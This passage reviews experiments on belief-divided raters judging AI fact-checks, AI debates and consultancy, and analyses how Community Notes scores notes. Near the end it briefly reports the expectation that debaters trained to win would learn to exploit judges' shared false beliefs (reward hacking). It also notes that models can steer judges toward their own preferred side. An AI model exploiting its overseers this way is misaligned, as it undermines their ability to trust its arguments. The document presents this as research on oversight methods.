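People may give an AI less weight if they associate it with their political opponents. *@Grok Is This True?* describes a survey experiment in which 1,592 Americans read fact-checks by Grok or Perplexity, two AI systems that answer questions on the social network X. Overall, the fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate. When participants knew which system had written the fact-checks, Democrats and Republicans responded differently to Grok but not to Perplexity.

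*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) tested the effect of distrust by warning some people, before they talked with an AI, that it favoured the other party. The warning made the AI less persuasive. Hiding an assistant's name might therefore help it reduce disagreement between groups, but if the assistant really is biased, raters would lose a reason to be cautious.

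Letting raters choose their own assistant creates a different problem. On X, the people who asked Grok for fact-checks were more often Republicans, and those who asked Perplexity were more often Democrats. When both systems checked the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one rated the claim true and the other false. If a rating company's workers chose assistants along the same lines, each assistant's errors would mainly affect one political group and create directional disagreement, whereas a single assistant's errors would be spread across the whole panel.

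### Assistance on questions of value

An assistant can also make groups agree on questions that have no correct answer. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 Democrats and Republicans discussed political topics and a city budget with a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. The participants didn't know the AI might be biased.

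After talking with the conservative version, Democrats cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. After talking with the liberal version, Republicans raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6. Participants who noticed the AI's bias were influenced no less than those who didn't, whereas in the other experiment, people who had been explicitly warned beforehand were influenced less.

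On obscure policies that conservatives usually support, the conservative version of the AI raised support among Democrats but had no detectable effect among Republicans, possibly because their support was already high. That would bring the parties closer, but only because Democrats had adopted more of the AI's position. A developer who collected ratings this way could mistake the AI's values for a consensus among raters.

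*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) proposes a division of labour that could avoid some of this influence. People list the information a good answer should contain, and the AI only checks whether each answer contains it. Raters with different values might still write different lists, but a developer could read them and see where they differ.

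## Debate experiments with judges who hold opposed beliefs

A judge in a debate hears a case for and against each answer, unlike a rater who sees only one AI assistant's verdict. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge can question it but hears no opponent. The researchers make this consultant defend the wrong answer about half the time.

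Two experiments grouped human judges by what they believed before the debate. In one, judges with opposed views on COVID-19 became more accurate by almost exactly the same amount. In the other, on little-known technologies, judges who started with a false belief improved more than those who started with a true one, and the gap between the two groups seemed to shrink by about a third.

### Mainstream and sceptical judges on COVID-19

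*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 650 people in the United States and chose 68 as judges. Half held mainstream scientific views on COVID-19, and the other half were sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work.

The judges decided whether claims about COVID-19 were true or false. The 121 claims came from a dataset that experts had checked against journal articles. One was that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical masks, and another was that hydroxychloroquine consistently helps hospital patients.

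In each session, a judge gave an answer and a confidence rating, went through three rounds with one or two copies of GPT-4o, and then answered again. Judges could question the AI between rounds. The AI could cite web pages, some reliable and some not, but judges couldn't open them. There were 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions, each lasting about 11 minutes.

| Protocol and judges | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change |
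|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | +6.9 |
| Debate, sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | +7.0 |
| Consultancy, mainstream | 63.4% | 55.9% | −7.5 |
| Consultancy, sceptical | 59.3% | 64.3% | +5.0 |

Mainstream judges were 2.2 points more accurate than sceptics before the debates and 2.1 points more accurate afterwards. Both groups improved by about the same amount, which resembles the parallel movement in survey experiments on the death penalty.

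The paper's abstract reports larger and less equal improvements, 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics. These figures compare accuracy after debate with accuracy after consultancy, so they don't measure the effect of debate alone. Debate raised mainstream judges' accuracy by 6.9 points and consultancy lowered it by 7.5, while the remaining 0.8 points of the difference existed before the AI argued anything. For sceptics, 2.7 of the 4.7 points existed beforehand, and the 4.7-point difference was not statistically significant.

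Rahman and colleagues also conclude that debate "equalizes" the two groups while consultancy favours sceptics. In their statistical model, a mainstream judge's odds of being right were 0.70 times a sceptic's after consultancy and 1.10 times a sceptic's after debate. But the effect of belief did not differ significantly between the two protocols (p = .13). The estimate for debate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.71 to 1.71. If sceptics are right 69% of the time, that interval is consistent with mainstream judges being right between about 61% and 79% of the time. The groups also began only 2 points apart, so there was little difference for debate to reduce.

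Practice and selection could also have made debate look better than consultancy. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first, and Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The gains within the debate sessions don't depend on the comparison with consultancy, but no group reconsidered the claims without AI, so we can't tell how much of those gains came from reconsidering alone.

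### Why consultancy hurt one group

Mainstream judges lost accuracy under consultancy because they gave way to the consultant more often than sceptics did. When a judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, 60.9% of sceptics kept their answer, compared with 39.5% of mainstream judges. The session counts imply that mainstream judges agreed with the consultant 78% of the time and sceptics 67%. A judge who always agreed with a consultant that is right half the time would score 50%, so mainstream judges' accuracy moved towards that figure as they deferred more.

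Rahman and colleagues write that a consultant's disagreement often triggered resistance, but their figures fit persuasion better. When a consultant opposed their answer, about half the judges who had been right gave it up, as did three-quarters of those who had been wrong. Perhaps people who distrust official advice on vaccines also distrust a fluent AI, but the study didn't test that, and the difference between the groups' accuracy after consultancy could be due to chance (p = .11).

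Consultancy also made the judges worse at assessing their own reliability. The Brier score measures this as the average squared difference between a judge's confidence, as a probability, and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Debate improved the judges' score from 0.272 to 0.231. Consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335, whereas reporting 50% confidence every time would have scored 0.25.

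How far these results apply to ordinary AI assistance depends on how often the assistant is wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of a consultancy judge. But the consultant in these experiments is wrong half the time by design, whereas Jain and colleagues' fact-checker was right about 88% of the time.

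In the COVID-19 sessions, judges finished with the right answer 84% of the time after a correct consultant and 37% of the time after a wrong one. If those rates stayed the same however often the consultant was right, judges would need a consultant that was right about 70% of the time to be as accurate as they were with debate (70.1%). With a more reliable consultant, they would be more accurate than with debate. Debate has the advantage when nobody can count on the AI being right that often, which is the situation it was designed for.

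### Equal accuracy with opposite mistakes

Two groups can be equally accurate while making opposite mistakes. Suppose the correct answer favours the mainstream view on 50 of 100 claims and the sceptical view on the other 50. The table shows how many claims of each kind the two groups might get right, and how much more often sceptics would choose the sceptical answer than the other group would.

| | Mainstream judges: right on mainstream-friendly / sceptic-friendly facts | Sceptics: right on mainstream-friendly / sceptic-friendly facts | Accuracy of each group | Gap in sceptical answers |
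|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before debate | 45 / 25 | 25 / 45 | 70% | 40 points |
| After debate, if judges learn unwelcome facts | 45 / 32 | 32 / 45 | 77% | 26 points |
| After debate, if judges learn welcome facts | 50 / 27 | 27 / 50 | 77% | 46 points |

In both versions of the debate, each group gains 7 points of accuracy and the groups remain equally accurate, but directional disagreement falls in one version and rises in the other. Rahman and colleagues report how often judges moved from wrong to right and from right to wrong, but not which side their mistakes favoured, so their results are consistent with either version.

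Their data could settle the matter. Someone would first have to label each claim by which answer favours sceptics, without seeing the judges' answers, and set aside claims that favour neither side, such as one about how flight shaped bats' defences against viruses. A regression could then predict whether a judge gives the sceptical answer:

log odds of a sceptical answer = a + bR + cS + dT + e(S × T) + f(R × T).

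Here R is 1 if the sceptical answer is correct, S is 1 if the judge is a sceptic, and T is 1 for answers given after the debate. The coefficient c measures how much further sceptics lean towards sceptical answers than mainstream judges do on the same claims, and f measures how much better both groups become at choosing the correct answer. A negative e would mean that debate had weakened the difference in lean. If e were zero and f large, the two groups would still answer more alike, even though the difference in lean had not changed.

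### False beliefs about unfamiliar technologies

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, designed their questions so that the direction of error was set in advance. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that they expected most people to know little about, including mirror-image molecules, exascale computers and pictures of black holes. For each one they wrote a true general statement and a false one, for example that humans have built aircraft that can fly faster than sound, and that they have not.

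They then wrote ten narrower questions on each topic, each with a true answer that fitted the true general statement and a false answer that fitted the false one. On supersonic flight, for example, the true answer to one question was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so restricted an existing market. The false answer was that it paid for exploratory research and then decided such flights weren't viable. A person who thinks supersonic aircraft don't exist will find the false answer more natural. Since every false answer fits the false general belief, the difference in accuracy between the two belief groups is also the difference in how far they lean toward that belief.

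The experiment produced 507 human judgments, one per person. Participants picked one of the two general statements, which sorted them into groups, and then answered a narrower question. Some then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three rounds and up to 100 words per turn, while others questioned a single consultant. Most then answered the same question again, but one group answered a different question on the same topic, to test whether the debate had changed more than a single answer.

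| Protocol | Belief at the start | People | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Correct | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate | Incorrect | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Debate | All | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a different question | Correct | 41 | 73.2% | 70.7% |
| Debate, then a different question | Incorrect | 48 | 31.3% | 47.9% |
| Debate, then a different question | All | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |
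| Consultancy | Correct | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Consultancy | Incorrect | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| Consultancy | All | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate significantly raised overall accuracy, from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028), though neither belief group's change was significant on its own after correction for multiple tests. Consultancy did not make people more accurate, but it raised their average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100. The debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its gain may be regression to the mean. After the sessions, it was 9 percentage points more accurate than the consultancy group, a difference that chance could easily produce in groups of this size.

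### Whether debate narrowed the gap

People with the correct general belief were 41.7 points more accurate than people with the incorrect one before the debate, and 25.8 points more accurate after it. Under consultancy the gap hardly changed, going from 22.9 points to 24.0. This makes it less likely that the gap narrowed under debate only because people considered the question a second time.

Carro and colleagues don't test whether the gap narrowed, but a rough calculation from their counts of changed answers gives a fall of 16 points, with a 95% interval from a 3-point rise to a 35-point fall. Another 232 people read the same kind of debate before a group discussion. If their answers from just after the debate are included, the gap among all 324 people fell from 36.7 points to 26.1, with an interval for the fall from just below zero to about 22 points. Debate probably reduced directional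 disagreement here, but the result falls just short of statistical significance.

Debate corrected mistakes at about the same rate in both groups. Among people who had first answered wrongly, 38% of those with the correct general belief switched to the right answer, as did 33% of those with the incorrect belief. The group with the incorrect belief seems to have gained more because it had more mistakes to correct. Its members were also more likely to abandon a right answer (28% against 12%), as one would expect if their general belief still inclined them toward the wrong one.

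Even so, most people who started with the false belief still chose the false answer after the debate. Irving and colleagues had worried about judges like these, who already accept the premise behind a debater's lie. Some people may also have revised the premise, based on results from a different question on the same topic. Accuracy among those with the false belief was 31.3% on the original question before the debate and 47.9% on the new one. But overall accuracy was 58.4%, which was not significantly better than guessing.

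Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them, so the scoring may count some well-informed answers as wrong.

### Votes and discussions among human judges

Carro and colleagues tested whether several judges would do better than one by sorting 216 people into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. The members of each group had not voted together, so the researchers combined their answers afterwards, once by majority and once by giving more weight to confident judges.

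| Belief held by most of the panel | Majority vote, before debate | Majority vote, after | Weighted vote, before debate | Weighted vote, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 66.7% | 83.3% | 72.2% | 86.1% |
| Incorrect | 19.4% | 41.7% | 19.4% | 44.4% |
| All panels | 43.1% | 62.5% | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Weighted voting gave the highest accuracy in the human experiments, 65.3%, but it beat simple voting by only two panels out of 72. Both kinds of panel vote also widened the accuracy gap between correct and incorrect prior beliefs. After the debate, panels with mostly correct beliefs were about 42 percentage points more accurate than panels with mostly incorrect ones, compared with a gap of 26 points between individuals.

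Voting removed some of the noise that remained after debate, but it could not remove a leaning shared by most of a panel, so the result depended heavily on who was on the panel.

Discussion among judges did not measurably improve their accuracy. After reading a debate, 127 people discussed it for 3 to 10 minutes in online rooms of two to four judges, where a coordinator encouraged everyone to take part. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Among those who had started with a false belief, accuracy was 48.0% both before and after.

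Another 105 people discussed the question with two AI judges that argued for opposite answers. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the change was not significant.

In earlier experiments, discussion helped when one worker knew a rule that another had missed. Here, everyone in a room had read the same debate, on a topic chosen because few people know about it. They were also told not to look anything up, so they had little new information to offer each other.

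### AI judges with assigned beliefs

Both teams repeated their experiments with AI judges, which are cheaper than people and let an experimenter choose each judge's belief. Carro and colleagues told each model what it believed about the general topic and asked it to answer from that perspective. The models could revise their view if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. The table shows accuracy before and after debate.

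| AI judge | Given the correct belief | Given the incorrect belief | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% | 78 points | 85 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% | 70 points | 94 points |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% | 72 points | 68 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% | 93 points | 92 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% | 93 points | 80 points |

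Debate pushed the two groups of judges apart in Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, brought them closer in Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had less effect in the other two models. Overall accuracy alone would not have shown the polarisation, because the two groups' changes largely cancelled out. For Claude Sonnet 4, overall accuracy fell only from 52.3% to 50.8%.

Consultancy had the opposite effect with Claude Sonnet 4. Accuracy fell from 92% to 75% among judges given the correct belief and rose from 11% to 21% among those given the incorrect one. The gap between the groups shrank from 81 points to 54, but overall accuracy fell slightly. The groups converged because judges in both often accepted whatever the consultant argued.

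Discussion among AI judges produced similar convergence. In panels of three Claude Sonnet 4 judges, debate raised accuracy from 91.2% to 97.1% among those given the correct belief and lowered it from 10.9% to 3.9% among the rest, widening the gap from 80 points to 93. After the judges discussed the question, the figures were 84.7% and 15.3%, a gap of 69 points. Overall accuracy stayed at about 50% throughout.

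The judges converged by conforming to the majority. Judges who were in the minority after the debate changed their answer during discussion 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for those in the majority. Minority judges who were right switched to the wrong answer somewhat more often than those who were wrong switched to the right one, but the difference was not significant.

Requiring the panel to agree lowered its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. But 4.1% of panels failed to agree, and Carro and colleagues counted these as wrong, which could account for most of the drop.

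Mixed panels did better. When Carro and colleagues drew seven judges from five models and gave them varied demographic profiles, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. On these panels, judges in the minority were more likely to adopt the right answer if they began wrong than to abandon it if they began right. The mixed panels differed from the others in both models and profiles, so it is unclear which mattered. Increasing panel size from three to seven did not significantly improve final accuracy, whether or not the panel was mixed.

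Smaller models also shared an error unrelated to any belief. With no assigned belief, Llama 3.1 8B was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the correct answer came first and 42.4% when it came second. In a panel of copies of that model, the judges would all lean toward the same side in a given debate. Showing each debate in both orders reveals this order effect.

### How far AI judges stand in for people

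Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the age, politics, background and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants. These imitation judges reached 78.5% accuracy after debates in which the debaters knew the judge's profile, and 77.3% when the debaters didn't. Human judges reached 70.1%, and GPT-4o without a profile reached 69.8%. Rahman and colleagues see such judges as promising supervisors for advanced AI.

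The imitation judges' higher accuracy doesn't make them good models of people who disagree. After debates, they gave the same answer as the matching human 66.1% of the time. Two judges with their accuracy but unrelated mistakes would agree about 61% of the time, because both are usually right. GPT-4o without a profile agreed with the humans slightly more often, at 67.9%. The profiles therefore seem to have done little to help the model predict which claims a particular person would get wrong.

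The assigned beliefs in the other experiment have the opposite fault of constraining the judges too much. In the rooms that mixed humans and AI, the accuracy gap between the two belief groups was 62 to 66 points among AI judges and 27 to 32 points among people. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have been balancing two instructions, one to keep to a perspective and one to revise it. A model that has information about Concorde but has been told to doubt supersonic flight differs from a person who has never heard of Concorde. The polarisation in Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 is better evidence about how those models follow instructions than about how people respond to debate.

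### Strong identities and weak beliefs

The two human experiments tested different kinds of belief. Views on vaccines and masks are often part of a person's political identity, while views on exascale computers rarely are. Carro and colleagues chose topics like exascale computers because people's prior beliefs about them are weak, so debate might work best there.

Only the experiment with weak beliefs, not the one with strong beliefs, measured the direction of judges' mistakes. Together, the experiments show that people on both sides can become more accurate, and they suggest that debate narrows disagreement caused by missing knowledge. They leave open whether debate reduces a bias that people have reasons to protect. Testing that would require claims whose mainstream and sceptical answers are clear in advance, and judges randomly assigned to debate or consultancy.

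Carro and colleagues suspect that debate helps most when it supplies information a judge lacks, and less when it has to overturn an existing belief. They cite *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), which found that debate helped AI judges only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Neither experiment trained its debaters to win. The AI systems were instructed to be persuasive, but they did not learn from thousands of verdicts which arguments work on which judges. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied debate as a training method in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They expect that, with current models, debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict what the debaters can do. If judges share a false belief, training would reward debaters for finding and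 using it, so the gains seen with untrained debaters may not hold for trained ones.

### Debates about values

Both experiments used only questions of fact, so they don't show how debate affects disagreement about values. Carro and colleagues explain that the topics on which people hold the strongest beliefs often have no correct answer to score against. A debate on such a topic might change people's minds without improving their judgement. They plan a separate study with other measures.

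An earlier experiment by the same group did use moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, but with an AI judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, first recorded which side four models favoured on 145 questions. They then gave each model a description of a judge with the opposite outlook and let the model choose which side to argue. The models tended to choose the side that would suit the judge, but they were more persuasive when they argued for the side they had originally favoured.

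The judge in that experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was told to stay objective and did not adopt the outlook described to the debaters, so the results can't show whether judges with opposed values would move closer together. They do suggest that such judges might agree for a bad reason. If both debaters are copies of one model, and that model argues better for the side it favours, a debate could move the whole panel towards the model's opinion even though each side had an equal chance to speak.

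## Deployed systems that count agreement across groups

Searches, AI assistants and debates are meant to change what raters think about an item. Other designs give raters no new evidence and instead change how the system combines their ratings. The best-known example is Community Notes, a programme on X (formerly Twitter) in which volunteers write notes correcting misleading posts and rate one another's notes. X shows a note to the public only if people who usually disagree with one another find it helpful.

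### Three rules for the same ratings

Suppose 25 people rate proposed notes for accuracy from 1 to 7, and a platform wants to show every note whose correct rating is above 4. Twenty raters belong to group A and five to group B. To keep the example simple, everyone in a group gives the same rating. The platform could count the ratings in three ways:

- Under simple majority, it shows a note if most raters score it above 4.
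- Under equal weighting, it averages group A's mean and group B's mean, and shows the note if the result is above 4.
- Under cross-group agreement, it shows a note only if both groups' means are above 4.

| Note | Correct rating | Offsets of A and B | Ratings by A and B | Simple majority | Equal weighting | Cross-group agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | +2 and −2 | 5 and 1 | Shown (wrong) | Withheld | Withheld |
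| 2 | 5 | +1 and −2 | 6 and 3 | Shown | Shown | Withheld (wrong) |
| 3 | 3 | +3 and 0 | 6 and 3 | Shown (wrong) | Shown (wrong) | Withheld |
| 4 | 3 | +2 and +2 | 5 and 5 | Shown (wrong) | Shown (wrong) | Shown (wrong) |

The two groups' offsets on note 1 are equal and opposite, so weighting the groups equally gives the correct rating of 3. The majority rule fails because group A has four-fifths of the votes.

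On notes 2 and 3 the offsets don't cancel. The two notes receive identical ratings although only one is accurate, so no rule based on these ratings alone can classify both correctly. Equal weighting shows both notes, while cross-group agreement withholds both. The platform has to choose between publishing some false notes and hiding some accurate ones.

Note 4 is false, but both groups rate it 5. An accurate note could receive the same ratings, so any rule that uses only the ratings and publishes the accurate note will also publish the false one.

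These rules determine how much of the directional disagreement reaches the final decision, but they don't reduce the disagreement itself. On a question of value, weighting the groups equally gives each member of group B four times the influence of a member of group A, and requiring cross-group agreement gives either group a veto. A veto is tolerable when it leaves a post without a note, but it is harder to apply to an AI system that has to answer a request one way or the other.

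### How Community Notes scores a note

X doesn't ask volunteers about their politics. It estimates their viewpoints from their past ratings, using a model that Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described when the programme still had that name:

predicted rating = global mean + rater intercept + note intercept + rater factor × note factor.

A "helpful" rating counts as 1 and a "not helpful" rating as 0. The rater intercept measures how lenient a person is. The rater factor places them on a single scale of viewpoints, and the note factor measures how strongly a note appeals to raters at one end of that scale. The fitting procedure searches for the numbers that best reproduce all the ratings, so people who keep disagreeing about the same notes end up at opposite ends. The scale has no preset meaning, but *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that in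 practice it follows politics closely, with left-leaning raters below zero and right-leaning raters above it.

The note intercept is the note's score, which measures how helpful people found the note beyond what their leniency and viewpoints would predict. In the 2022 version, X showed notes that scored at least 0.40 and labelled those that scored −0.08 or below "not helpful". Notes in between stayed at "needs more ratings".

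Suppose the global mean is 0.3, all raters are equally lenient, left-leaning raters have a factor of −1 and right-leaning raters have a factor of +1. Two notes each get eight helpful ratings out of ten:

| | Helpful ratings from the left | Helpful ratings from the right | Average rating | Note factor | Note intercept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First note | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.2 | Not shown |
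| Second note | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | Shown |

For the first note, the model predicts 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 from the left and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 from the right, which matches the ratings exactly. The factor term accounts for the part of the support that followed viewpoint. The second note's support didn't follow viewpoint, so all of it counts towards the score.

If ten left-leaning raters call a note helpful and nobody else rates it, the ratings can't show whether the note is good or merely appeals to the left. A note intercept of 0.7 would fit them, and so would a note factor of −0.7. Wojcik and colleagues settle such cases with a penalty on large values, which is five times heavier for intercepts than for factors. The best compromise is then an intercept of about 0.12 and a factor of about −0.58, far below the score needed for publication. (In the two-note example, these penalties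 change the scores by less than 0.01.)

In this two-sided example, a note's score is the average of the left's mean and the right's mean, minus the global mean. Community Notes therefore works much like weighting the two sides equally and setting a high bar. To be published, a note must score at least 0.40, which requires the two sides' means to average at least 0.7. Even if everyone on one side finds the note helpful, at least 40% of the other side must agree.

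The two sides get equal weight only if they are equally far from zero. The score describes how a neutral rater would respond, so raters closer to neutral count for more. If the left-leaning raters were at −0.25 and the right-leaning raters at +0.75, the left's mean would get three-quarters of the weight.

Manipulators can exploit systems that count agreement across groups. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, point out that ratings from neutral raters affect a note's score most, and that the model treats new raters as neutral until it has enough of their ratings to place them. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites simulations in which 5 to 20% of raters, acting together, could keep helpful notes from appearing.

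A single factor can also miss some group differences. If raters divide by party on one note and by nationality on another, one factor can't describe both divisions well. Wojcik and colleagues tried adding a second factor, but it reduced the prediction error only from 0.076 to 0.073 on the small dataset available then. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) revisits the question with the full data. It also points out that a small language community may have too few raters for even good notes to get support from both sides.

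According to documentation updated in February 2025, X has since added separate versions of the model for different regions and topics, and a rule that uses the two sides explicitly (X, 2025). Under this rule, a note becomes "not helpful" if at least three raters on each side of zero have rated it, each side's mean is 0.4 or lower, and the average of the two means is 0.3 or lower. By March 2025, X was also holding back every note for at least 30 minutes, and for up to 180 minutes if a separate model predicted that the note would lose its helpful status.

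### From partisan ratings to notes both sides accept

Volunteers in the early programme rated along party lines. MIT Sloan's *New research highlights how Twitter is working to reduce spread of misinformation* (2022) reports a study by Allen, Martel and Rand in which Democrats called 83.1% of other Democrats' notes helpful but only 43.3% of Republicans' notes. Republicans called 87.1% of other Republicans' notes helpful but only 25.9% of Democrats' notes. Before adopting the current model, the programme recommended a note if at least 84% of its ratings were helpful. A Republican's note that got the average 87.1% from Republicans would therefore have passed if only Republicans had rated it.

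Volunteers mostly flagged posts by political opponents, but when professional fact-checkers examined 57 flagged posts, at least one fact-checker considered the post misleading in 86% of cases. The ratings don't show that either side was wrong about the posts it chose to correct. Partisans may be good at finding their opponents' mistakes even if they judge their opponents' corrections poorly.

Wojcik and colleagues compared the new model with the 84% rule by surveying Twitter users who were not in the programme. People who saw a note chosen by the 84% rule were 22% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the new model, the reduction was 41%. But the team had used this survey to choose among several algorithms, which tends to exaggerate the chosen algorithm's advantage. A later survey of 15,935 people found a reduction of about 26%, though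 it included some notes that scored too low for publication.

In the later survey, the notes' effect on belief didn't differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans, as in most of the survey experiments on political evidence. But nearly 80% of Democrats called the selected notes somewhat or extremely helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans. In the earlier survey, switching to the new model had raised perceived helpfulness by about 3 percentage points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans. The new model selected notes that divided the parties less, but a large gap remained.

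The switch may also have changed how volunteers rate. It took place in March 2022, and a banner in the rating screen announced it to volunteers. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, studied ratings from around the time of the switch and concluded that it reduced polarisation.

This could happen without anyone changing their mind. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026) explains that volunteers' standing improves when their ratings match a note's eventual status, and that newcomers need a good enough standing before they can write notes. A partisan who wants to write notes therefore has a reason to predict what the other side will accept. Similarly, paying survey respondents for correct answers narrowed partisan gaps.

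The notes that survive this process seem accurate, at least on one subject. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the programme, cite a study by Matthew Allen and colleagues in which 97% of the notes examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were judged entirely accurate. They also cite Drolsbach and colleagues, who found that people trust fact-checks more when a note explains what is wrong with a post than when a generic label flags it as misinformation. Neither result shows how many accurate notes the public never sees.

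### Notes that never appear

Most Community Notes never reach the public. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that raters reached consensus on only 11.5% of notes, while 88.5% stayed at "needs more ratings". *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found that the share of notes rated helpful has been falling since May 2024. Displayed notes can also disappear as more ratings arrive. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that this happened to 30.2% of notes that had once qualified for display.

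A note effectively needs ten ratings to be shown, and Miller and colleagues found that 54% of notes waiting for more ratings in June 2026 had fewer than ten. More raters could resolve those cases. The rest had enough ratings but no consensus, either because the notes were poor or because the two sides disagreed about good notes.

Mohammadi and colleagues cite a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that X never showed 74% of accurate notes on misleading posts about the 2024 American election. They also cite Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, who found that accurate notes are less likely to qualify when the subject is more polarising. Requiring agreement across groups led to the same mistake with note 2. Accurate notes are least likely to qualify on the subjects where directional disagreement is greatest, which are often the subjects where a correction matters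 most.

Simulations suggest that the Community Notes algorithm suppresses far more helpful notes when ratings are sparse. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) tested the algorithm on invented notes whose true helpfulness was known. When all 2,000 raters rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm suppressed only 1.3% of the helpful ones. In larger simulations with sparse ratings, it consistently suppressed more than 40%.

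Waiting for agreement also delays notes. Mohammadi and colleagues cite an estimate by Renault and colleagues that notes take 15 hours on average to appear, by which time a post has typically reached 80% of its audience. In late 2025, X added a second scoring model that can publish notes with fewer ratings. *Needs More Ratings* proposes going further and publishing a note once it has the kind of support that was enough for earlier notes.

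Goyal and colleagues would instead give some raters more weight. Their version of the model replaces the note intercept with

rater's sensitivity to quality × note quality.

A rater has high sensitivity if their ratings, after the model removes leniency and viewpoint, closely track the note quality estimated from everyone's ratings. On 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 election, this version needed 26 to 40% fewer ratings to match the standard model's accuracy. The improvement is mostly a reduction in rater noise. Accuracy here means closeness to the score a note would get with many more ratings, since nobody knows each note's true quality.

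Weighting raters this way could make a shared error harder to correct. If most people on both sides believe the same false claim, the few who recognize it as false will look insensitive to quality and lose influence. The 2022 model has a similar risk because it drops raters whose early ratings match notes' provisional labels less than 66% of the time. That filter and another based on the notes people had written removed about half of all raters and ratings.

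### AI systems that write for both sides

Community Notes has allowed AI systems to propose notes since September 2025, but people still decide which ones appear. Miller and colleagues report that the number of helpful notes per day had risen by 86% a year later. The most productive system is the Community Writer, built with Grok models by SpaceXAI, which runs Community Notes. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those rated helpful, while using only 22% of raters' votes. It saves votes by deleting its notes when early ratings suggest they will fail.

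Li and Bakker ran an independent test from November 2025 to January 2026, comparing 1,614 notes written by their AI system with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. 13.07% of the AI notes were rated helpful overall, against 18.02% of the human notes. But the AI notes usually arrived later and had a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes. Having fewer ratings lowers a note's score, because the penalty pulls the score towards zero equally strongly however many ratings the note has, while each extra rating adds evidence that can move the score away from zero.

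When Li and Bakker looked at individual ratings instead, AI notes did better. The table gives the average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, implied by one of their statistical models.

| Raters | Human notes | AI notes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 0.75 | 0.85 | +0.10 |
| Neutral | 0.79 | 0.88 | +0.10 |
| Right-leaning | 0.73 | 0.74 | +0.01 |

Li and Bakker conclude that AI notes win broader acceptance across the political spectrum than human notes. The AI notes were more popular overall, but nearly all the gain came from left-leaning and neutral raters, so the gap between left-leaning and right-leaning raters grew from 0.03 to 0.11. Individual AI notes may still be no more divisive than human ones, because some people write notes that please the left and others write notes that please the right, and those leanings could cancel in the average for human notes.

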